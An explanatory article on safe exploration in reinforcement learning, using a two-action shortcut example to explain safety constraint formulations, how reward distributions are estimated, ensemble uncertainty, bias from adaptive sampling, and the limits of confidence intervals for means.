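# Estimating reward distributions and deciding when exploration can stop in safe reinforcement learning

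## The problem: learning what actions pay when trying them can do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent chooses an action, receives a number called the reward from its environment, and over many rounds shifts its choices towards actions that bring more reward. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Each reward shows only what one action brought on one occasion, not what the alternatives would have brought, so to find the best action the agent must at some point try actions it has no good reason yet to prefer.

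Exploration means taking an action for what it reveals, and not only for the reward the agent expects from it. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far. An agent that explores in a board game may lose some points, but a robot, a dosing algorithm or a program with access to a company's files can cause harm while it learns. In those settings, the usual advice to try everything often enough is no longer acceptable. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn when trying actions can do harm, and much of it concerns deciding when the agent has tried enough.

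### Basic vocabulary

A state is the information an agent needs about its present situation to predict what its actions will do. A delivery robot's state, for example, might be its position and remaining battery charge. Rewards are usually random, so an action in a given state has a reward distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reward. The action's mean, or expected, reward is the average of those rewards weighted by their probabilities. Two actions can have the same mean and very different distributions. For example, one action might always give a reward of 1, while another gives 102 or −100 with equal probability. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each one.

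Researchers pose the learning problem in two standard forms. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent has to look ahead, since an action that gives a high reward now may lead to a state where only low rewards are available. A bandit problem has no states. The agent chooses from the same actions every round, each with its own unknown reward distribution, and its choices don't change the actions or their distributions. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so researchers call the actions arms.

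A learner is usually scored by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. In a bandit, if the best arm has mean μ* and the arm chosen in round t has mean μ(t), regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(t) over those rounds. Every learner has some regret because it starts without knowing the environment, so what matters is how fast regret grows. If it grows in proportion to T, the agent is still losing as much per round after a million rounds as it did early on, and has in effect stopped improving. Good algorithms do far better. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) cites the best achievable rate for a given two-armed problem, which grows only as the logarithm of T divided by the gap between the two means.

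### A running example

A simple example is a bandit with two actions. Declining always gives a reward of 0. The second action is either harmless, always giving a reward of 1, or harmful, giving 1 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01. The agent does not know which. The second action could be a shortcut in operating a machine, with the reward measured in minutes saved. A harmless shortcut saves a minute every time. A harmful one saves a minute in 99 out of 100 uses, on average, and otherwise jams the machine for 200 minutes.

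The mean reward of the harmful version is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01. An agent that knew which version it faced would therefore always take the second action if it were harmless and decline it otherwise. But a single trial nearly always gives a reward of 1 in either version.

Declining the second action adds 1 to regret each round if the action is harmless, and trying it adds 1.01 in expectation if it is harmful. The two errors are almost equally bad by this measure, although only trying the harmful action can produce a reward of −200. People must therefore mean more by safe exploration than low regret.

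### Why an agent has to explore at all

Because exploration can do harm, a designer might use the greedy algorithm, which never explores and always takes the action with the highest estimated mean reward. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, mainly benefits future users, and makes a system harder to build.

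The classic objection to always choosing the action with the highest average reward uses a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the agent samples each arm once, and by bad luck the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. The worse arm's average will stay above 0 because it has had at least one success, so the agent never pulls the better arm again and that arm's average stays at 0. If the better arm returns 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse arm with probability 0.4, the agent gets stuck this way with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

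Banihashem and colleagues showed mathematically that the failure can occur even when agents have some reason to explore. In their model, a succession of self-interested agents faces the same two arms. Each agent sees the full history and controls a short run of consecutive rounds. Each pull subtracts a small amount from the agent's reward, and the agent may skip a round for a reward of 0. Exploring can benefit an agent because what it learns in its first round can help it in the next. Yet for any fixed run length, there is a positive probability that the agents collectively abandon the better arm after a limited number of pulls, and expected regret grows in proportion to time. This happens in typical instances, not only in specially constructed ones.

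Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when greedy learners succeed in problems with a finite list of candidate reward functions. The answer depends on whether there is a decoy, a false candidate under which an inferior arm would be best, but which gives the correct mean for that arm. An agent that has settled on that arm sees the same rewards it would see if the decoy were true, so it never has a reason to switch. If a decoy exists, then for some starting data the greedy algorithm has a positive probability of getting stuck forever. Otherwise, its regret grows only logarithmically.

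The running example has a decoy when the second action is harmless, because declining would be the best choice under the harmful hypothesis and gives a reward of 0 under both hypotheses. If the agent assigns probability p to the harmful hypothesis, it expects a trial to give (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1.01) = 1 − 2.01p, which is negative once p exceeds about 0.498. An agent that starts with p at 0.6 therefore declines and learns nothing. After a thousand rounds p is still 0.6, and the agent has forgone a total reward of 1,000. If the second action is harmful, there is no decoy, because an agent that keeps taking it gathers evidence against it, though it loses an expected 1.01 per trial.

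Always declining is perfectly safe in this example, and a designer might well accept the lost reward. But the size of that loss depends on a fact that the agent can't learn if it always declines.

### What "safe" can mean

Authors use "safe exploration" for several different requirements, and an agent can meet one of them while violating another.

The most popular approach measures harm separately from reward. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise reward while keeping the cost under a limit (or, with the sign reversed, keeping a safety score above a threshold). *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses this formulation, called the constrained MDP. It tolerates poor reward during learning but requires the expected total cost, with later costs discounted, to stay within the limit in every episode. It also measures regret against the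 best policy that stays within the limit.

The separation stops an agent from accepting harm in exchange for reward. In the running example, somebody chose the reward of −200 for a jammed machine. If they had chosen any value above −99, the harmful action would have had a positive mean reward, and an agent that maximised expected reward would have kept taking it despite the jams.

How much protection a cost limit gives depends on how it is defined. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common versions. Some limit the expected total cost of an episode, some the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and some the cost at each step. The strictest require the limit to hold with probability 1. Suppose each −200 carries a cost of 1 and the agent tries the harmful action ten times. The expected cost is 0.1, and the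 probability of at least one −200 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. An expected-cost limit of 0.1 allows all ten trials, whereas requiring zero cost with certainty forbids even the first. The probability of at least one harm can never exceed the expected number of harms. The survey describes work that uses this inequality to replace the probability limit, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on the expected number.

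In some systems, an expert can write down which states are safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel) gives the example of a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can specify ranges of pitch, roll, position and speed from which it would land safely if its controls shut down.

**Reward above a baseline.** Moldovan and Abbeel also consider a chemical plant whose operators already have a reasonable policy and want to cut costs by adjusting the process. The plant has to stay in production, so revenue must cover expenses during the experiments. Safety here means keeping expected reward from falling below a floor, which is on the same scale as the reward. In the running example, the baseline is declining, so the floor is 0. An agent that averages over its uncertainty may then make a trial if it puts the chance of harm below 0.497. If the floor must hold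 whichever version is true, the agent cannot make any trials.

Many guarantees for exploration in MDPs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that this rarely holds in practice. For example, a crawler robot searching an earthquake site can wedge itself in rubble. In their small grid world, every square had a height from 1 to 5, and the agent could see only the heights next to squares it had visited. It could drop down any cliff but could climb only one unit at a time. R-max, a standard algorithm that steers the agent towards whatever it has not yet seen, went down into regions it could not leave. Their explorer took a step only when it could guarantee a way back from what it had seen so far, and it uncovered the whole region connected to its starting point. Steps it had ruled out could become permissible once it had seen more of the terrain.

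The running example passes this test trivially because a bandit has no states to get stuck in. After a reward of −200, the agent faces the same choice in the next round and can decline. If the −200 also came with lasting damage, the agent would be in a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward it can obtain.

**No catastrophic reward.** A single outcome can be so bad that no run of good ones makes up for it. This requirement concerns the lower tail of the reward distribution, which the mean can describe poorly. If the harmful version in the example gave a reward of −200 once in a thousand trials instead of once in a hundred, its mean would be 0.999 − 0.2 = 0.799, well above the baseline. An agent concerned only with expected reward would keep taking the action indefinitely, but an agent required never to risk −200 would have to refuse it.

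It would also have to know about the −200 beforehand. If the first trial of an action must be certain to be safe, that assurance has to come from something other than trials of the action, such as an engineer's assumptions, a simulator, older data, or a person the agent can ask. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, start their agent with a conservative policy they assume is safe, and the agent falls back on it whenever it predicts that its cost might exceed the budget.

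The harm exploration can do also depends on where it happens. During training, an agent can often explore in a simulator or a closed test environment, where engineers reset it after a failure. A deployed agent tries actions on real machines and people, and each trial affects them immediately.

### What the example leaves open

Suppose the agent has tried the second action fifty times and received a reward of 1 each time. The average is exactly 1, which is what a harmless action always gives, but a harmful one would also produce fifty straight 1s about three times in five. The agent has to decide whether to estimate the mean reward, the chance of a −200, or the whole distribution, and what it can conclude from that estimate. If fifty trials are too few, it also has to decide how many would be enough, given that each further trial of a harmful action has an expected reward of −1.01. Finally,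 if it looks at its results after every trial, it needs to know when it may stop.

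## How an agent estimates a reward distribution from observations

### The mean and the variance

The simplest estimate of an action's mean reward is the average of the rewards it has produced so far. The agent can update this average without storing every reward. It keeps a count n and the current average m, and when a new reward x arrives, it adds one to n and then adds (x − m)/n to m. To estimate the spread, it also keeps a running sum S of squared distances from the average. For each new reward, it adds (x − old m) × (x − new m) to S, and S/(n − 1) estimates the variance. Its square root estimates the standard deviation, which has the same units as the reward.

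Dividing the standard deviation by √n gives the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the average and the true mean. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many observations. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) restates the textbook guarantee for independent draws from one fixed distribution. The average is unbiased, meaning that its mean over many repeated samples equals the true mean, and in large samples the range within 1.96 standard errors of the average covers the true mean about 95% of the time.

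In the harmful version of the running example, the standard deviation is about 20, because one reward in a hundred is 201 lower than the others. After 100 trials, the standard error is about 2, which is about twice the size of the true mean of −1.01. The agent needs about 40,000 trials to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

The agent also has to estimate that standard deviation from the same rewards. After fifty rewards of 1, it calculates a mean of 1, a variance of 0 and a standard error of 0. If the next reward is −200, the mean drops to −2.94 and the standard error rises to 3.94. The standard error is therefore least reliable before the agent has observed the rare outcome that accounts for most of the variance.

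### The whole distribution curve

Many distributions share the same mean and variance. To estimate the whole distribution, the agent can compute the empirical distribution function, which gives, for every number x, the fraction of observed rewards at or below x. With n observed rewards, the function climbs from 0 to 1 in steps, rising by 1/n for each one. For the rewards 1, 1, −200 and 1, it is 0 below −200, 0.25 from −200 up to but not including 1, and 1 from there on.

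With more data the staircase converges on the true curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far apart the two can be at the worst point:

P(largest vertical gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2, the best possible value. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives a somewhat stronger result.

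The agent needs 738 observations to estimate the whole curve to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Setting both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738. The answer is the same for every reward distribution because the bound applies to probabilities and does not depend on the size of the rewards.

That generality makes the inequality less useful when a rare reward is very large. The curves for the harmless and harmful versions of the second action are never more than 0.01 apart. After 738 straight 1s, a band of 0.05 around the staircase still includes a distribution that gives −200 with probability 0.05, whose mean is −9.05. If the agent didn't know that −200 was the worst possible reward, the band would put no lower limit on the mean, since a reward of minus two million could have that 0.05 probability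 instead. Narrowing the band to 0.01 takes 18,445 trials. An agent that knew that only two versions were possible could tell them apart in far fewer, but this inequality doesn't use such knowledge.

### Updating a prior

Bayesian methods use prior knowledge. Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, with an unknown success rate θ. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ before any trials. The Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible.

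Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. For 8 successes in 10 trials, that probability is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + 8, b + 2). The update adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Under this distribution, θ has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.48 and 0.94.

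The prior acts like data the agent already had. If it had started from Beta(20, 20), which concentrates belief around 0.5, the same ten trials would have given Beta(28, 22), with a mean of 0.56. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the two priors give means of 0.80 and 0.79, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

After fifty trials of the running example that all give a reward of 1, the sample mean is 1, but the agent's expected reward depends heavily on its prior. Suppose the agent knows that the reward is always either 1 or −200 and has a flat prior over the probability of −200. Its posterior after the fifty trials is Beta(1, 51), which gives −200 a mean probability of 1/52. The expected reward is then 1 − 201/52, or about −2.9, and it becomes positive only after 200 straight 1s. An agent that considers only the harmless and harmful versions, and initially thinks them equally likely, has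 an expected reward of about +0.24 after the same fifty trials.

With more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one number per outcome, and each observation adds one to the number for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the shortcut can save a minute, save nothing or jam the machine, and the agent starts from (1, 1, 1). After eight trials that save a minute, two that save nothing and no jams, the numbers are (9, 3, 1). Dividing each number by their total of 13 gives the estimated probabilities, so the agent still assigns a jam a probability of 1/13, or 0.077, with a standard deviation of 0.071.

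*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses Dirichlet updating to make an agent cautious. The agent counts which state follows each action instead of which reward, but the arithmetic is the same. It can see which nearby states are unsafe but does not know how likely its actions are to take it there. For each action, it estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming that it will then choose the actions it believes are safest.

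The expected risk alone doesn't show how well an action has been tested. The agent therefore also approximates the variance of its belief about the risk, and combines the mean and variance using Cantelli's inequality. For any quantity with mean μ and variance σ², the chance of exceeding μ + λ is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). In the three-outcome example, this means the chance that the jam probability exceeds 0.2 is at most 25%. The exact chance is 0.8¹², about 7%, so the bound is loose. But a risk over several steps combines many uncertain probabilities and has no such simple formula.

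### Total return and one-step reward

Counting works when the agent can try each action in each state many times. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it has to carry over what it learned in similar states. Kernel methods do this by weighting observations from neighbouring states. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network on all the data and relies on it to generalise.

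Most of these networks estimate returns. The return is the total reward from now on, with rewards k steps ahead usually multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. Ordinary methods estimate its mean, whereas distributional reinforcement learning estimates its whole distribution. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, give the equation at its core:

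Z(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here Z is the random return, r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution.

An agent that has learned the distribution of returns has not necessarily learned the reward distribution of any one action, because the two can look very different. For example, the harmful shortcut gives 1 or −200 on a single use, but the undiscounted total over a hundred uses is 100 with probability 0.37, −101 with probability 0.37, and lower otherwise. In an MDP, the return also depends on the agent's later choices and on random moves between states, so it can vary widely even when every individual reward is fixed.

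*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) describes the distribution of returns by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that 90% of returns fall below. A network takes in a state and an action and outputs estimates of N quantiles, at the levels 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on. Training penalises an estimate of the 0.9 quantile nine times as heavily for a return above it as for a return equally far below it, which pushes the estimate towards the value that 90% of returns fall below. The agent can train without waiting for a complete return, by using the reward it has just received plus γ times the network's own estimates for the next state.

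The number of quantiles limits what such a network can represent. With fifty quantiles, the lowest level is 1/51, or about 0.02. If a designer applied this method to the one-step reward of the harmful shortcut, the correct value for all fifty quantiles would be 1, because the −200 occupies only the lowest 0.01 of the distribution. The network would need a hundred quantiles for even one of them to be −200.

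A wide distribution of returns reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with unlimited data. Exploration needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Malekzadeh and colleagues warn that agents that seek out aleatoric uncertainty keep revisiting risky states, because more visits don't reduce the randomness.

Clements and colleagues separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by training two networks from different random starting weights. Half the mean squared difference between the networks' matching quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance between their quantiles estimates the aleatoric part. If one network puts three quantiles at 0, 10 and 20 and the other puts them at 2, 12 and 22, the epistemic variance is 2 and the aleatoric variance is about 67. Most of the variance is aleatoric, so more data could do little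 to narrow the distribution. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies the same kind of split with a full ensemble of separately trained models instead of a pair.

### How well disagreement matches actual error

Ensembles are now the usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in large problems. Models trained from different random initializations are expected to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree where data are sparse. Several studies from 2026 compared this disagreement with the models' actual errors. Most of them concern models that predict the next state rather than the reward, but the estimator works the same way for both.

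In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published system that learns a simulator of a four-legged robot from recorded data. Five predictors each forecast the robot's next state, and the system subtracts their disagreement from the reward so that the robot avoids situations the simulator models badly. Disagreement ranked the errors well over forecasts of up to 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

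However, the disagreement greatly understated the forecast error. If it had measured the error correctly, the truth would have fallen within one standard deviation of the forecast about 68% of the time. It did so only 16% of the time one step ahead and 4.6% of the time over 100 steps.

Singh found several reasons. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they have little room to differ. The system also feeds the average of the five forecasts back to all of them at every step, which prevents their differences from building up as the error does. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length brought coverage close to 68%, but the range of two standard deviations still covered only 84% at 100 steps, where 95% would be correct. Singh used one robot and one dataset and trained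 no policy, so it is unknown how much the faulty scale would harm a robot's behaviour.

An agent choosing where to explore next needs only the ranking of its uncertainty estimates. But if it stops exploring once its uncertainty falls below some threshold, the size of those estimates has to be right, and Singh's results suggest that such an agent would stop much too early.

Even the ranking can fail outside familiar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error on data resembling the task behaviour, and an inconclusive 0.027 on data from random behaviour. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block. Under normal conditions, the correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by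 the fifteenth step of a forecast. When they made the floor slippery, physical error nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by 23%. Changing the lighting without changing the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

Khan and Šiljak traced this to the predictors ignoring the block's motion. Removing all signs of that motion from the input frames barely changed the forecasts, even on the slippery floor, where the motion was the evidence that something had changed. Because all three models ignored this evidence, it could not make their forecasts differ. Their ensemble was small and only lightly trained, but the original, fully trained model ignored the block's motion too.

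*CARE-VI* (2026) points out that disagreement measures only how errors differ between models, so it cannot reveal an error they all share. In the running example, five networks trained on fifty 1s would all predict 1, whichever version of the action had produced the data. A theoretical paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), argues that disagreement does not track epistemic uncertainty even in principle. Where training fixes the predictions, disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. Elsewhere, it depends on how large the designer made the random starting weights.

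One remedy is to build disagreement into the ensemble. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found on a synthetic task that an ordinary ensemble became overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. They added a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels these functions where there are data, but elsewhere they still make the networks disagree. The choice of function determines how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The ensemble stayed uncertain in the gaps when the functions were smooth random waves, but became overconfident again when they were randomly initialised networks, the usual choice.

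### When the agent chooses its own data

The sample mean is guaranteed to be unbiased when the number of observations does not depend on their values. A learning agent breaks this condition because it repeats actions that have gone well and neglects those that have gone badly. If an action's early rewards are high by chance, the agent takes it again, and later rewards bring the average back down. But if they are low by chance, the agent drops the action and its average stays too low.

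Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under common selection rules the average of every action is too low in expectation, unless its rewards don't affect how many times the agent takes it. Their smallest example is a greedy agent that samples each of two arms once, then takes a third and final sample from the better-looking arm (arm 1 in a tie). With the success rates used earlier, 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, there is a 0.16 probability that arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds, which leaves arm 1's average at 0. Otherwise the agent samples arm 1 again, which on average pulls its average towards 0.6. The expected average for arm 1 is therefore 0.552, which is 0.048 too low, and arm 2's is too low by the same amount.

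An agent can underestimate an action's reward without abandoning the action completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who takes two samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over all possible first averages, the expected final average is −0.141. Denrell also shows that a Bayesian learner with the correct prior has no such bias on average across the environments the prior allows. But when the prior and the rewards are normal and better first impressions lead to more sampling, more than half of such learners still end up with an estimate below the prior mean.

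In a long run the bias is usually small. Wang and colleagues calculated it for UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average and shrinks the bonus as the agent samples that arm more often. Compared with the standard error, the bias is tiny when one arm is clearly best and largest for arms tied for best. With two tied arms and a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a bias of about 0.13 standard errors after a thousand rounds and 0.10 after a million. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. An analyst can also avoid the bias by setting aside some observations, not using them to choose actions, and estimating the mean from them.

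The stopping rule, by contrast, can bias an estimate upwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, analyse an observer who samples until an event first occurs and then estimates its probability as one divided by the number of trials. If the true probability is μ, the estimate averages μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), which is always too high. An agent that takes the harmful shortcut until the first jam and then gives it up follows the same stopping rule. If the true jam probability is 0.01, its estimate averages 0.047, because an early jam inflates the estimate far more than a late one lowers it. Its estimate of the mean reward averages about −8.3, while the true mean is −1.01.

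## Why a confident estimate can leave the distribution unknown

Suppose the agent has now tried the second action a hundred times and received a reward of 1 every time. The average is 1 and the sample variance is 0, but the agent may still not know the reward distribution. Four claims are easy to confuse here: (1) the confidence interval for the mean is narrow, (2) the procedure behind the interval is right 95% of the time, (3) the agent's posterior is concentrated, with nearly all its probability on one hypothesis, and (4) the agent knows the reward distribution. Each claim can be true while the next is false. Even an agent that knows the distribution can't tell what reward the next trial will bring.

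### Narrow intervals and reliable procedures

After a hundred rewards of 1, the standard error is 0, so the textbook 95% interval shrinks to the single point 1. If the action is harmful, its true mean is −1.01, which the interval misses. A harmful action produces a hundred straight 1s with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When the hundred trials include between one and five rewards of −200, the interval is wide and covers −1.01. Overall, the nominal 95% interval covers the harmful action's mean in about 63% of samples, and nearly all the misses come from samples of a hundred 1s.

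If the agent knows that every reward is either 1 or −200, it can use a better procedure, which keeps every jam probability that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing so few jams. After a hundred 1s, those probabilities range from 0 to 2.95%, since 0.9705¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The interval for the mean reward then runs from −4.93 to 1. Intervals built this way contain the true mean in at least 95% of samples, whatever the jam probability. But this one contains both 1 and −1.01, so the agent can't use it to determine which version it faces.

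A 95% confidence level describes the procedure before the data arrive, and may imply little about the interval it then produces. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a procedure that takes two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The result contains the true mean half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees it knows whether it contains the mean.

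Their longer example is a lost submersible, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers must use them to work out where the hatch is. Half the time the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the interval between them contains it. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the hatch is certainly between them, since neither bubble can be more than 5 metres from it. If they surface 1 metre apart, the interval is narrower but less reliable, with only a one in nine chance of containing the hatch if the rescuers had no reason to favour any location beforehand.

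Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory of confidence intervals, denied that the stated percentage was the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. People still read it that way. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings in every population studied, including people with long experience.

### What the agent should believe after a hundred rewards of 1

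The agent needs a prior to calculate the probability that the action is harmful. If it starts with even odds, and a harmless action produces the record with probability 1 and a harmful one with probability 0.366, Bayes' rule gives the harmful version a probability of 0.366/(1 + 0.366), or about 27%. The expected reward of another trial is 1 − 2.01 × 0.27, or about +0.46, so an agent that maximised expected reward would take the action despite a 27% chance that it was the wrong choice. The agent's interval can therefore be reliable while its posterior still leaves substantial doubt about whether the action is harmful. More trials would resolve that doubt, and the next section calculates how many.

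The 27% also depends on the assumption of even prior odds. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that when the prior used for inference differs from the one that generated the cases, there are always false hypotheses that often receive high posterior probability. Suppose that 90% of the shortcuts the agent meets are harmful. Then 77% of those that give a hundred straight 1s will be harmful, and another trial of one of them has an expected reward of −0.54. The agent still takes the trial because its calculation, though correct, starts from even odds.

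### The assumption behind every interval for a mean

The interval from −4.93 to 1 depended on knowing that no reward is worse than −200. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that without some restriction of this kind, no useful confidence interval for a mean exists. Their theorem applies to any class of finite-mean distributions that has a distribution for every possible mean and contains every mixture of its members. If a procedure's interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in such a class, it must also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time.

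The proof adds a loss so rare that the sample will probably miss it. For example, a safe action always gives 1, while a risky action has a one-in-a-million chance of giving −2 billion and otherwise gives 1. The risky action's mean is about −1,999, but it gives only 1s in 99.99% of runs of a hundred trials. If a procedure's interval contains −1,999 in at least 95% of runs of the risky action, it must therefore contain −1,999 in at least 94.99% of runs of the safe one. The loss can be made as rare and as large as we like, so a valid interval for the safe action must extend downwards without limit.

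If a test of whether the mean is 0 gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, its chance of detecting any other mean is also at most 5%. An agent could do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. The theorem still applies if the agent decides after each observation whether to take another, as long as it is certain to stop eventually, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Estimating a different mean reward for every state is at least as hard. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes this point about regression, the general problem of predicting an average outcome from a set of inputs.

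Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) point out in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that if the variance is known only to be finite, any procedure that returns finite confidence intervals has a worst-case coverage of zero. The agent can still estimate the mean well, with a typical error that is a known multiple of the standard deviation divided by √n. But it doesn't know the standard deviation and can't safely estimate it from the sample, so it may have an accurate estimate without being able to tell how accurate it is.

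Hammouda and colleagues measure the difficulty with an "effective sample size", which is the number of observations multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from moderate rewards. With a hundred observations and 95% confidence, a reward counts as moderate only if its squared distance from the mean is at most about 33 times the variance. For the harmful shortcut, the squared distance of the −200 is 99 times the variance, so only the 1s count as moderate. They supply 1% of the variance, which gives a hundred trials an effective sample size of one. With an effective sample this small, the best possible intervals are about as long as the standard deviation, which is 20 here. The agent also has to assume a lower limit on the moderate share, because no procedure can learn that share from the data and shorten its intervals accordingly.

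In practice, agents assume something about the tails. The simplest assumption is that rewards are bounded. *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) constructs valid two-sided intervals for rewards with known upper and lower limits. A cautious agent needs only a floor, the worst possible reward, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) proves the validity of a test for this case. To apply the test to the shortcut, the agent adds 200 to every reward, so the floor becomes 0 and each observation becomes 201. The p-value for a candidate mean m on the new scale is (m/201)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 0.05 at m = 195.07. Subtracting the 200 gives a lower limit of −4.93, the same as before, but the agent no longer assumes that only two rewards are possible.

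That limit depends heavily on the floor. If the designer can rule out only rewards below −20,000, the same hundred rewards of 1 give a lower limit of −589.

Many bandit algorithms assume instead that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from the mean are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution with a stated scale. With a scale of 1, a hundred rewards of 1 give a standard 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.27. This interval would rule out the harmful version, but a harmful action violates the assumption. A scale of 100.5, half the range, is guaranteed to be valid for any rewards between −200 and 1, but it widens the interval to 27 on each side of the average.

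A weaker assumption is that the agent knows an upper limit on the variance or some other moment. If it knows the variance is at most 400, Chebyshev's inequality puts the mean within 8.9 of the sample average with 95% confidence. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses such limits and notes that, by Bahadur and Savage's result, estimating the mean with a guarantee is impossible if the agent knows no such limit in advance.

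If rewards vary smoothly, an agent can use evidence from one situation to learn about similar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn*, a 2026 bandit paper, studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to an action whose reward has an upper limit but may be arbitrarily negative. The paper assumes that the reward is Lipschitz in the input, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If that multiple is 10 and a machine setting of 0.5 has a reward of 1, then a setting of 0.6 can't have a reward below 0. When rewards are random and only their mean is smooth, the agent still needs some limit on rare losses at a single setting.

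### Certainty about a wrong model

Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses the agent started with. If the truth isn't one of them, the model is misspecified, but the posterior can still concentrate. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that for a finite list of hypotheses, under mild conditions, the posterior probability converges to 1 on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-likelihood under the true distribution exceeds the log-likelihood under the hypothesis.

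For example, suppose a shortcut jams the machine once in a thousand uses, which gives it a mean reward of 0.799. The agent considers only two possibilities, a harmful version that jams once in a hundred uses and a nearly harmless one that jams once in a billion. A typical thousand trials include one jam, which multiplies the odds of the harmful version by ten million. The 999 rewards of 1 multiply those odds by 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.000044, so the thousand trials together multiply them by about 436. After ten thousand trials the agent is almost certain that the mean reward is −1.01, and it stops using the shortcut even though the shortcut is worth taking.

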